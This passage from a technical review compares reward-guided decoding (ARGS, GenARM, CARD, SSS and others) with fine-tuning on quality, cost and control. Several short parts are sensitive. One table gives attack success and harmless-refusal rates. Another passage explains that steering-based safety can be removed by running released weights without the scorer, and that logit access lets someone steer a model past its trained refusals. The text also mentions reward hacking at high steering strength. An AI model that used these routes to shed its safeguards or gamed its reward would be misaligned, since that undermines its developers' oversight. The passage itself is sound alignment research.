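| Successful attacks with harmful requests | 54.0% | 43.1% | 67.8% | 64.8% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 4.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Helpfulness, rated by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.03 | 8.12 | 7.66 | 8.09 |
| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge (school science) | 84.0% | 92.0% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | 44.1% | 51.4% | 39.5% | 37.3% |

With the 8B pair, steering improved all five measures. It made attacks less successful without making the model refuse more harmless requests. With the 3B pair, replies to everyday requests became more helpful, but accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 2.2 points, about twice the standard deviation between runs.

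The comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the reward model, because the base models differ too. However, best-of-N sampling with 64 responses raised the 3B model's MMLU-Pro accuracy to 44.2% using the same weaker reward model, so that model could evidently pick out better answers once they were complete. The most likely reason for ARGS's drop is that it applied the reward model to unfinished answers.

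### Helpfulness against harm

A single steering score can make a model both more helpful and more dangerous. Suppose a base model can respond to a risky request in three ways. The table uses invented numbers to show the reward-tilted distribution at β = 1, first with a reward for helpfulness alone and then with a penalty for harm added.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Harm | Tilted by reward | Tilted by reward − 2.31 · harm |
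|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Safe advice | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Dangerous instructions | 0.20 | 2 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Rewarding helpfulness alone raises the chance of dangerous instructions from 20% to 53%. With the penalty, that chance falls to 10%, and safe advice becomes the most likely response.

Developers often set such a penalty by hand. Chittepu and colleagues calculate it from a limit on average harm, such as the 10% in this example. Their method, LARA, uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and steers with

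combined score = reward − λ · harm

Raising λ never increases the average harm of the reward-tilted distribution, so LARA can find the right λ by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. The search needs only a small set of prompts with several responses from the unsteered model. LARA reweights these responses to estimate the average harm at each λ instead of generating new text.

The calculation is exact only for the reward-tilted distribution over whole responses. Under token-by-token steering, a λ calculated for a 10% limit may allow more or less harm, so a developer would have to measure the harm in the steered text and adjust λ. The limit also applies to the average over prompts, so the model could give dangerous instructions most of the time on a few prompts and still meet the limit if its responses to the rest were safe. A λ calibrated on everyday questions may also be too low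 for requests from people trying to cause harm.

In experiments, LARA improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness with both token-level steering and methods that choose among complete responses. Best-of-N sampling gave the best results among the methods that leave the base model frozen.

### Whether steering adds knowledge

Steering may only bring out what the base model can already do, and much of the evidence fits this view. Large improvements are possible without new knowledge because every later hidden state depends on the tokens chosen so far, so one early choice can redirect the whole response.

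Suppose a model answers a maths question correctly 40% of the time if it replies at once and 70% of the time if it works through the steps. Without steering, it begins with "First" and shows its working 20% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 46%. If steering raises the probability of "First" to 80%, accuracy rises to 64%. At β = 1, this takes a score gap of 2.8 between "First" and the other tokens. A scorer that favours orderly answers could produce that gap even if it cannot do mathematics.

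Wang and colleagues' energy-based decoding, which revises complete responses with the help of a reward model, gives some evidence that steering can make a model try to solve a problem far more often without teaching it any new mathematics. They applied it to models with no instruction training, which often continue a question as if it were ordinary text. On Math500, a set of maths problems whose final answer must appear in a box, the method raised the share of Llama-3-8B's responses with a boxed answer from 3.2% to 28.5%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 1.6% to 4.2%. If only boxed answers count as correct, the proportion of boxed answers that were correct fell from half to about 15%.

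Models that were already better at mathematics gained much more. Olmo-3-7B went from 36.6% to 70.4% on the same test, and Qwen3-8B-Base from 69.0% to 79.2%. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, increasing the reward model from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. If the mathematical ability had come from the reward model, the larger one should have helped more. The base model also wrote all 16 candidates that the method considers per question (four initial responses and twelve rewrites), so a correct answer had to appear among those.

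Wang and colleagues also compared each base model with its instruction-trained version on 1,000 questions. The average correlation between which questions the two answered correctly rose from 0.256 to 0.385, which they interpret as a shift toward the trained model's behaviour. Part of the rise may reflect the better formatting, because a model that gets almost everything wrong cannot correlate strongly with one that gets many questions right.

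Steering can add knowledge to the text when the scorer has information that the base model lacks. Suppose someone asks who founded a small company, and the base model spreads its probability over many names, with 1% on the right one. A scorer that has the answer gives that name 5 points and the others 0. At β = 1, the right name's probability rises to 60%, and greedy decoding picks it unless another name's base probability is more than 148 times its own. Preference vectors similarly add personal style, since a user's vector holds information about that person's writing that the base model never had.

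A scorer can add a fair amount of information to a response, because each choice among ten candidate tokens conveys up to log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a scorer that ranked the right option first could supply the answer with one token. ARGS's 7.3-point gain on that test therefore doesn't show whether the knowledge came from the base model or the scorer. The reward model in that experiment was itself built on Llama-3.1-8B, so it probably started with much the same knowledge as the base model. It may have helped mainly by ranking good answers above bad ones, which is often easier than producing good answers.

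Under masked top-k, the scorer can supply the founder's name only if each token of the name is among the base model's candidates at the step where it is needed. The base model still generates most of the surrounding text. If it has learned nothing about the founder, it may follow the correct name with an invented birthplace or career, and a scorer that has learned only the name can't prevent that. Steering can add a fact that neither model would have produced alone, but a true fact that neither model has learned can get into the text only by chance.

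### Grading with the score that steered

Many of these experiments use a model to measure success, sometimes the same reward model that did the steering. Khalaf and colleagues compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. Similarly, text selected for a high score is more likely than average to be overrated by the reward model.

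In a simple case, the bias makes up half of the measured gain. Suppose a reward model's score for a response is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Tilting the distribution over whole responses by this score at β = 1 raises the average score by 2 but the average quality by only 1. A second reward model with errors of the same size would measure the correct gain of 1 if its errors were independent of the first model's, but 1.5 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

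Shared training data makes such correlations likely. In RAD's sentiment test, the reward model and the classifier that graded the text were different networks, but both had learned from SST-2, a dataset of movie reviews. Two of the fine-tuned systems in that comparison had an even greater advantage, because their training used the grading classifier. When Rashid and colleagues had people compare replies on UltraFeedback, PARGS also beat ARGS, Controlled Decoding and DPO, which is more convincing than the reward scores alone.

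Judges such as GPT-4 don't use the steering score, but they have their own biases. *SyRuP* found that GPT-4o mini's rating rose by about 0.11 points for every 100 extra words. GenARM's replies averaged 395 words and the unsteered model's 278, and adjusting for length reduced GenARM's lead from 0.49 to 0.37. The adjustment barely changed SyRuP's own rating, and a second judge, DeepSeek-V3, ranked the main methods in the same order.

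The human evaluation in *SyRuP* is limited evidence for the method because it included only pairs of replies in which GPT-4o mini already preferred SyRuP to GenARM. Twenty people compared 40 such pairs and chose SyRuP in 55% of the judgments and GenARM in 24%, with the rest ties. This shows that people often agree with GPT-4o mini when it favours SyRuP, but the evaluation did not test how often they would disagree when it favours GenARM.

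An independent grader is most useful for finding the point where more optimisation stops helping. Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-N sampling, under certain conditions, average true quality switches between rising and falling at most once as N increases. If an accurate grader shows quality rising and then falling, a developer doesn't need to test larger values of N. The proof doesn't extend to token-by-token steering, where a higher β can redirect the text at any step. A developer therefore has to test each value of β they might use.

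Those tests should also use responses as long as the ones people will see. RAD's continuations stopped at 20 tokens, the original ARGS replies at 128, and Lin and Zhang's helpfulness replies at 150. *SyRuP* allowed up to 1,024 tokens, and its steered replies averaged 318 words. Its gains show that steering can work over several paragraphs, but *SyRuP* keeps the weight on the learned reward very low.

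## Steering compared with fine-tuning: quality, cost and control

Preference fine-tuning takes a lot of computation once, during training, while steering adds a little computation at every token but lets people change the preference without retraining the model. In published tests, the best steering methods have come close to DPO and PPO in quality and sometimes beaten them. Most of those tests used small models, and their results for individual methods conflict.

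### Head-to-head results

An early comparison favoured steering. Khanov and colleagues steered a fine-tuned OPT-1.3B with ARGS and trained other copies of it with PPO and DPO on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). The average reward was 5.98 with ARGS, 5.88 with PPO and 5.65 with DPO. However, these scores came from the same reward model that steered ARGS, which gave ARGS an advantage over DPO. PPO had a similar advantage because it was trained against that reward model.

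Xu and colleagues found the opposite when GPT-4 compared replies from ARGS with those from a DPO-tuned LLaMA-7B. The table gives their results and Rashid and colleagues' results for PARGS. The remaining comparisons were ties. CARDS, which chooses among short segments of text, is a different method from CARD.

| Steering method | Base model and task | GPT-4 preferred steering | GPT-4 preferred DPO |
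|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | LLaMA-7B, HH-RLHF | 24% | 71% |
| Transfer-Q | LLaMA-7B, HH-RLHF | 31% | 64% |
| CARDS | LLaMA-7B, HH-RLHF | 38% | 54% |
| GenARM | LLaMA-7B, HH-RLHF | 48% | 45% |
| PARGS | GPT-2 Large, TL;DR | 59% | 40% |
| PARGS | Llama-2-7B, HH-RLHF | 27% | 59% |
| PARGS | Zephyr-7B, UltraFeedback | 65% | 28% |

GenARM's lead over DPO is too small to distinguish from a tie, because with 300 prompts the standard error of the gap is about 5.6 points. On UltraFeedback, human raters, like GPT-4, preferred PARGS to DPO. They chose PARGS in 60% of comparisons and rated 25% as ties, but there were only 20 comparisons.

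*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a faster method, FaRMA, on somewhat newer models. The next table gives average rewards from the PARGS and FaRMA experiments. Each experiment used a whole-response reward model as the grader, not the scorer used for steering. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Steering method | Base model and task | Unsteered | Steered | DPO | PPO |
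|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARGS | GPT-2 Large, TL;DR | −0.11 | 2.36 | 0.81 | 2.41 |
| PARGS | Llama-2-7B, HH-RLHF | −1.42 | −0.88 | −0.79 | – |
| PARGS | Zephyr-7B, UltraFeedback | −0.18 | 0.21 | −0.57 | – |
| FaRMA | Llama-3.2-1B, TL;DR | 0.98 | 2.05 | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| FaRMA | Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF | 1.18 | 1.80 | 1.73 | 1.92 |
| FaRMA | Zephyr-7B, UltraFeedback | −1.62 | −1.20 | −1.22 | – |

Each average covers only 50 or 100 prompts, and most of the standard errors are between 0.1 and 0.3. FaRMA is therefore indistinguishable from DPO on all three tasks and from PPO on the two tasks where PPO was tested, and PARGS is indistinguishable from PPO on summaries. PARGS's lead over DPO on summaries and UltraFeedback is too large to be chance.

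### Why the results disagree

The choice of judge explains only part of the disagreement about ARGS. GPT-4 also compared ARGS with PPO in the OPT experiments and rated ARGS at least as good 72% of the time. The fine-tuned models in those experiments may have been poor. On Khanov and colleagues' measure of how rarely phrases recur, DPO scored 0.096 and ARGS 0.322, so the DPO model's output was probably very repetitive.

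DPO's results vary widely. With Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback, it lowered the average reward by 0.39 in the PARGS experiment and raised it by 0.40 in the FaRMA experiment. The two experiments used different graders, but a steering method that beats DPO in the PARGS experiment has beaten a model that DPO had made worse. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) shows similar variation on small recent models. Averaged over eight kinds of task, Llama-3.2-3B scored 6.33 before preference training, 6.45 after DPO and 6.23 after PPO. It scored 6.62 after SimPO and 2.12 after ORPO, two relatives of DPO. With SmolLM-3B, only PPO improved on the starting model, raising the score slightly from 4.84 to 4.94.

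The size of the scorer may matter too. On HH-RLHF, PARGS lost to DPO with a scorer about 20 times smaller than the base model, while GenARM tied with DPO using a scorer as large as the base model. The two methods also train their scorers differently, so size is only one possible reason.

For narrower targets, Deng and Raffel compared RAD with PPO and Quark, another fine-tuning method, on GPT-2 Large. The toxicity of the worst continuation averaged 0.183 with RAD (at β = 50 and k = 20), 0.218 with PPO and 0.196 with Quark. RAD's text was more fluent than PPO's and slightly less fluent than Quark's. The scores for PPO and Quark came from an earlier study that used an older version of the toxicity grader, so the small differences in toxicity are weak evidence that one method is better. Fine-tuning did better on sentiment. After negative prompts, 43% of PPO's continuations were positive at a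 perplexity of 15.2, compared with 44% of RAD's at a perplexity of 16.7.

Hu and colleagues make the strongest claim for steering more recent models. They steer only the tokens where the base model is uncertain. In several settings, steering as few as 20% of tokens made Qwen3 base models match or beat Qwen's own instruction-trained versions. Those versions are a stronger baseline than a model from a quick DPO run, because Qwen's developers trained them far more extensively.

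The comparison covers harmlessness, helpfulness and similar goals, but not everything that instruction training teaches. The grader also came from the same Skywork family as the reward model that supplied the scorer's training targets. The grader and the reward model have different base models, but they may share errors that favour the steered text.

### Small scorers for large models

Steering is most attractive when the base model is too large to fine-tune. Xu and colleagues tested this with the Tülu 2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each with a DPO version. They trained one 7-billion-parameter scorer and used it to steer all three models. On AlpacaEval 2, their method, GenARM, beat DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it recovered more than 70% of DPO's improvement. It also beat best-of-16 sampling at every size.

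A small scorer can help because the large model still supplies the content. Suppose the large model assigns 90% probability to a correct date and 10% to a wrong one. A scorer that rates both dates equally leaves those probabilities unchanged. If the scorer favours the wrong date by 70% to 30%, multiplying the probabilities at β = 1 and renormalising still leaves the correct date at 79%.

The strict cap on quality that Shen and colleagues predict would apply only if the large model imitated the small one completely. That happens only as the steering strength β grows without limit, because at any fixed β the large model's logits remain in the sum. A milder version of their argument is that a small scorer misses distinctions a large model could learn from the same comparisons. GenARM's results fit this version, since it recovered a smaller share of DPO's gain at 70 billion parameters. However,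 Shen and colleagues report that LLMdoctor, their own small-scorer method, outperforms DPO.

Shrinking the scorer may reduce the gain in reward even with small models. On HH-RLHF, a FaRMA scorer as large as the base model raised the average reward by 0.62, and a scorer half that size raised it by 0.23. The comparison used 50 prompts, so the difference is suggestive at best.

### Steering against a LoRA for each user

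The natural way to fine-tune for personal style is to train a separate LoRA adapter for each user. Song and colleagues compared CARD with one such system, OPPU, on Qwen3-8B. CARD did better on all six tasks. On news headlines, for example, its ROUGE-1 score was 0.218, compared with 0.152 for OPPU. CARD also beat PROPER, which fine-tunes for groups as well as individuals, on all six tasks.

OPPU was a weak baseline here. It scored 0.152 on headlines, compared with 0.146 for no personalisation, and it gained more than 0.01 on only one task, writing paper abstracts. One reason may be that it is difficult to train a whole adapter on one person's short history, but the training signal also differed. CARD learned by contrasting the user's text with a model's version of the same text. Training a per-user LoRA on the same pairs would show how much of CARD's lead comes from steering and how much from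 the data.

The steered model can also be smaller. CARD scored 0.188 on headlines with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, still above OPPU with 8 billion parameters.

### From k reward calls to one

The amount of compute steering needs depends mainly on how many times the scorer runs for each generated token. A conventional reward model has to run on a separate text for each candidate token.

Caching avoids much of this work. If each token in the scorer attends only to earlier ones, the internal results for the existing text don't change when a new token arrives, so the scorer can store them and process only the candidates. For a 128-token response with 20 candidates per step, the scorer then processes 2,560 response tokens instead of about 165,000. Deng and Raffel built RAD this way, but they note that storing and copying the results uses GPU memory, which reduces the number of responses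 a GPU can generate at once.

A scorer with one output for every token in the vocabulary needs only one pass per step, so it processes 128 tokens for the same 128-token response, whatever the value of k. GenARM and FaRMA both work this way, but FaRMA's score estimates the reward of the best possible completion of a partial response.

### Measured cost and speed

Deng and Raffel estimate that RAD with 20 candidates multiplies the computation per token by 3.4 when GPT-2 Small steers GPT-2 Large, but only by 1.03 when the same scorer steers LLaMA 65B. The scorer uses the same amount of computation in both cases, but LLaMA 65B needs about 90 times as much per token as GPT-2 Large. Rashid and colleagues estimate that PARGS with ten candidates adds 4.3 times the base model's computation with GPT-2 Large and 0.47 times with Llama-2-7B, whereas best-of-10 sampling adds nine times regardless of the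 base model.

Actual times also depend on the software. Xu and colleagues measured the time to generate 128 tokens on one GPU with a 7-billion-parameter base model and a scorer of the same size:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| GenARM | 7.3 |
| ARGS | 7.7 |
| CARDS | 87 |
| Transfer-Q | 131 |

ARGS was hardly slower than GenARM here, even though it scores every candidate separately. The likely reason is that a GPU can process a small batch of candidates in about the time it takes for one. In the FaRMA experiments, by contrast, ARGS was more than six times slower than the single-pass scorer on summaries:

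| Method | Minutes for 100 summaries | Minutes for 50 dialogue replies |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, DPO or PPO | 2 | 2 |
| FaRMA | 5 | 5 |
| FaRMA, half-size scorer | – | 3 |
| CARDS | 17 | 20 |
| Controlled Decoding | 29 | 27 |
| PARGS | 31 | 31 |
| ARGS | 32 | 26 |

Khanov and colleagues' own measurement falls between these extremes. With OPT-2.7B and ten candidates, ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding. A single-pass scorer therefore always saves computation, but how much time it saves depends on how efficiently the alternative scores its candidates in parallel.

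CARDS is slow for a different reason. It discards segments that score too low, so it called the base model 305 times per summary, though it called the reward model only 33 times. FaRMA called each model 53 times. CARDS's ten replies to the same dialogue prompt were also nearly identical, with an overlap of 0.86, compared with 0.24 for FaRMA, 0.34 for DPO and 0.42 for PPO.

Steering fewer tokens can reduce computation further. Hu and colleagues combined their selective steering with best-of-N sampling and reached the same quality as ordinary search methods with three to six times fewer passes through the language model.

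### Steering through speculative sampling

Speculative sampling speeds up a large model by having a small draft model propose several tokens at a time. The large model checks them all in one pass, accepts some, and replaces the first one it rejects. The standard rules for accepting and replacing tokens leave the large model's distribution unchanged.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, turned this into a steering method called SSS. They fine-tune the draft model with DPO, but base the acceptance test on the draft model as it was before DPO:

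probability of accepting token v = min(1, p(v) / d(v))

Here p is the large frozen model and d is the draft model before DPO. The tuned draft proposes preferred tokens more often, and the test doesn't penalise those tokens for being proposed more often. No reward model runs during generation.

Suppose the large model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The draft model gives them 0.5 each before DPO, and 0.8 and 0.2 afterwards. SSS always accepts the first token. It accepts the second 80% of the time and otherwise replaces it with the first. The final probabilities are 0.84 and 0.16. Adding the draft's log-ratio to the large model's logits at β = 1 gives 0.857 and 0.143, so SSS comes close to ordinary steering with that score. The example shows that SSS does not generally reproduce the reward-tilted distribution exactly, although Li and colleagues state that it does.

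The metrics were average reward on HH-RLHF, scored with the reward model from the ARGS experiments, and seconds per response. Best-of-N used ten samples for Llama and five for the OPT models.

| Large model and draft | Unsteered | SSS | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 0.5B draft | 5.63 in 6.5 s | 6.14 in 10.7 s | 6.37 in 58.0 s |
| OPT-6.7B, 125M draft | 3.21 in 5.5 s | 3.88 in 7.8 s | 3.28 in 22.7 s |
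| OPT-13B, 350M draft | 3.13 in 9.5 s | 4.06 in 13.6 s | 3.49 in 69.4 s |

SSS was three to five times faster than best-of-N, but 40% to 65% slower than the unsteered model. Speculative sampling is fast only when the large model accepts most of the draft, and DPO moves the draft model away from the large one. With the smallest draft model, the share of tokens accepted under the standard acceptance test fell from 33% to 8%. Even with the new test, SSS ran the large model 86 to 115 times for responses of up to 128 tokens. Li and colleagues didn't compare SSS with fine-tuning the large model, so the results show that it improves responses with little compute, but not that it matches DPO.

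### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

A fine-tuned model runs at the same speed as the original, so its higher training cost eventually pays off if people use it enough. Let F be the cost of fine-tuning, S the cost of training the scorer, and c the extra cost of steering one token. Steering is cheaper until the number of generated tokens reaches

break-even = (F − S) / c

To put numbers on this, assume that a forward pass takes two operations per weight for each token, and that a backward pass takes twice as many. DPO also runs a frozen copy of the starting model, so it needs about eight operations per weight for each training token. A scorer without such a copy needs six, and using it needs two. If the base model has N weights, the scorer has n, and both train on the same T tokens, then

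break-even = (8N − 6n) · T / (2n) = (4N/n − 3) · T

For 62,500 comparisons, each between two 400-token texts, T = 50 million. The table shows the break-even point for a 70-billion-parameter base model and 400-token replies.

| Scorer | Generated tokens | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, one pass per step | 50 million | 125,000 |
| 7B, ten passes per step | 185 million | 460,000 |
| 7B, one pass per step | 1.85 billion | 4.6 million |
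| 0.5B, one pass per step | 28 billion | 70 million |

A service that sends 100,000 replies a day would break even with the single-pass 7-billion-parameter scorer in about 46 days. A research group running a few thousand test prompts would not generate enough replies to break even.

This calculation favours steering in several ways. It leaves out the prompts, which the scorer must also read. With 1,000-token prompts, the break-even point falls from 4.6 million replies to about 1.3 million. The calculation also ignores the memory that the scorer occupies and the somewhat lower cost of fine-tuning with LoRA. However, one scorer can sometimes serve several base models, which makes steering more competitive. With five base models of the same size, the break-even point for the single-pass 7-billion-parameter scorer rises to nearly 10 billion tokens in total.

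The training times measured in the FaRMA experiments are less favourable to steering. For summaries, training the FaRMA scorer took 70 minutes on four A40 GPUs, or 280 GPU-minutes, while DPO with LoRA took 150 minutes on one A40. With a scorer as large as the base model, steering took more GPU time than DPO both to train and to run, so it had no break-even point. The same was true on the other two datasets.

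The PARGS scorer took 72 minutes of A100 time to train, compared with 106 for PPO, but it added about 17 seconds to the generation of each summary. If generation used the same type of GPU, PPO required less total GPU time after only about 120 summaries.

Memory can matter more than the total, though. Fine-tuning needs enough memory to hold the model and its training state at once. PPO also loads two models in addition to the one being trained, and DPO loads one. A developer who can run a 70-billion-parameter model but can't train it may choose steering even if its total is higher in the long run.

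### Changing and mixing preferences

With steering, an operator can change β between replies or replace the scorer without changing the base model. PPO and DPO fix both the preference and its strength during training, so a developer normally has to train again to get a different balance.

Several preferences can share one sum. For helpfulness and harmlessness, GenARM uses

corrected logit = base logit + β₁ · helpfulness score + β₂ · harmlessness score

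Xu and colleagues trained one scorer for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and varied their weights, β₁ and β₂, while keeping β₁ + 0.2 · β₂ = 1. At β₁ = 1 only helpfulness counts, at β₁ = 0.5 the harmlessness weight is 2.5, and at β₁ = 0 it is 5.

Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with two training methods for balancing helpfulness and harmlessness. Rewarded Soups fine-tunes one model for each quality with DPO and averages their weights in the desired proportions. Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains a new model for every balance. When GPT-4 judged responses to 500 prompts, GenARM offered better combinations of the two qualities than Rewarded Soups and did about as well as the separately trained models. The same two GenARM scorers also steered a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca model, which Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to fine-tune.

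One prompt asked how to post a tweet that looks as if it came from the president. A model fine-tuned only for helpfulness explained how to do it, and one fine-tuned only for harmlessness refused. GenARM, with helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, advised against impersonation and suggested quoting the president's real tweets or using a parody account.

Mixing adds computation at every token because each additional scorer needs its own pass. Two scorers as large as the base model roughly triple the computation. Rewarded Soups produces a single model that runs at normal speed, so it needs less computation when the balance rarely changes. Preferences can still conflict even when their balance is adjustable. PAD, for example, lost helpfulness when it steered toward three qualities at once.

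### Serving many users

Preference vectors take far less storage than per-user LoRA adapters. A CARD vector of 128 numbers takes 256 bytes at two bytes per number, so a million users need 256 megabytes. Song and colleagues give the size of a per-user LoRA as proportional to its rank times the model's width times its number of layers. For Qwen3-8B at rank 8, that product is about 1.2 million numbers, or 2.4 megabytes, so a million users would need 2.4 terabytes. Real adapters are often several times larger because they modify more than one matrix per layer.

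Fitting the vector also takes less compute than training a LoRA adapter. CARD applies its correction after the frozen model has finished its computation, so training needs only forward passes through the model and a small update to the vector, whereas LoRA has to backpropagate through the layers. When a request arrives, the server looks up 128 numbers instead of loading and merging an adapter.

Song and colleagues also suggest keeping the vector on the user's device for privacy. This works best if the model runs there too, because otherwise the device has to send the vector to the server, where it may reveal something about how the person writes. CARD, as they formally describe it, also builds each prompt from the user's past texts, so a service that did this would still receive those texts.

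### Who can add steering, and who can remove it

Steering at decoding time requires the model's next-token scores, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only finished text. RAD needs only these scores, not the weights. CARD also needs the hidden states, so in practice only whoever runs the model can use it. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, unless the provider trains the model for its customers.

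The scorer and base model also need compatible vocabularies. GenARM and SSS work with a score or probability for each token, which is straightforward only if both models divide text into the same tokens. Li and colleagues chose their model pairs accordingly. A reward model that reads text can work with any base model, though RAD's weaker effect on LLaMA suggests that a mismatch still weakens the steering.

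Whoever controls the decoding software can turn steering off by setting β to zero. This helps the operator of a hosted service, who can withdraw a faulty scorer at once, return to a model whose behaviour is already known, and compare steered and unsteered probabilities at any token. Users of the service can't turn steering off because they don't have access to the decoding software.

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, which is a weakness when those weights can be downloaded. If a developer relies on steering to prevent harmful replies and then releases the base model, anyone can run it without the scorer. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so undoing it takes further training or some other modification. Fine-tuning isn't permanent protection either, because a person with access to the model's logits can steer it away from the behaviour its developers trained into it.

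### Using both together

Many steering experiments, including the main ones with ARGS and CARD, start from a fine-tuned model, so more of its candidate tokens are good. SSS instead fine-tunes only the small draft model and leaves the large one frozen.

It makes sense to fine-tune for behavior that should hold for every user, such as following instructions and refusing dangerous requests, and to steer for preferences that vary between users or change often. A developer can also try out a new preference by steering, adjusting β until the replies look right, and fine-tune only once the preference has settled and use is heavy enough to pass the break-even point.

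The strengths add up if both stages pursue the same reward. A model fine-tuned ideally at strength β₁ has response probabilities proportional to p(y | x) · exp(β₁ · r(x, y)). Reweighting its responses at strength β₂ gives

p(y | x) · exp((β₁ + β₂) · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

A value of β that was safe for the original model may over-steer a fine-tuned one or lead to reward hacking, so the developer has to choose β again after every round of fine-tuning.
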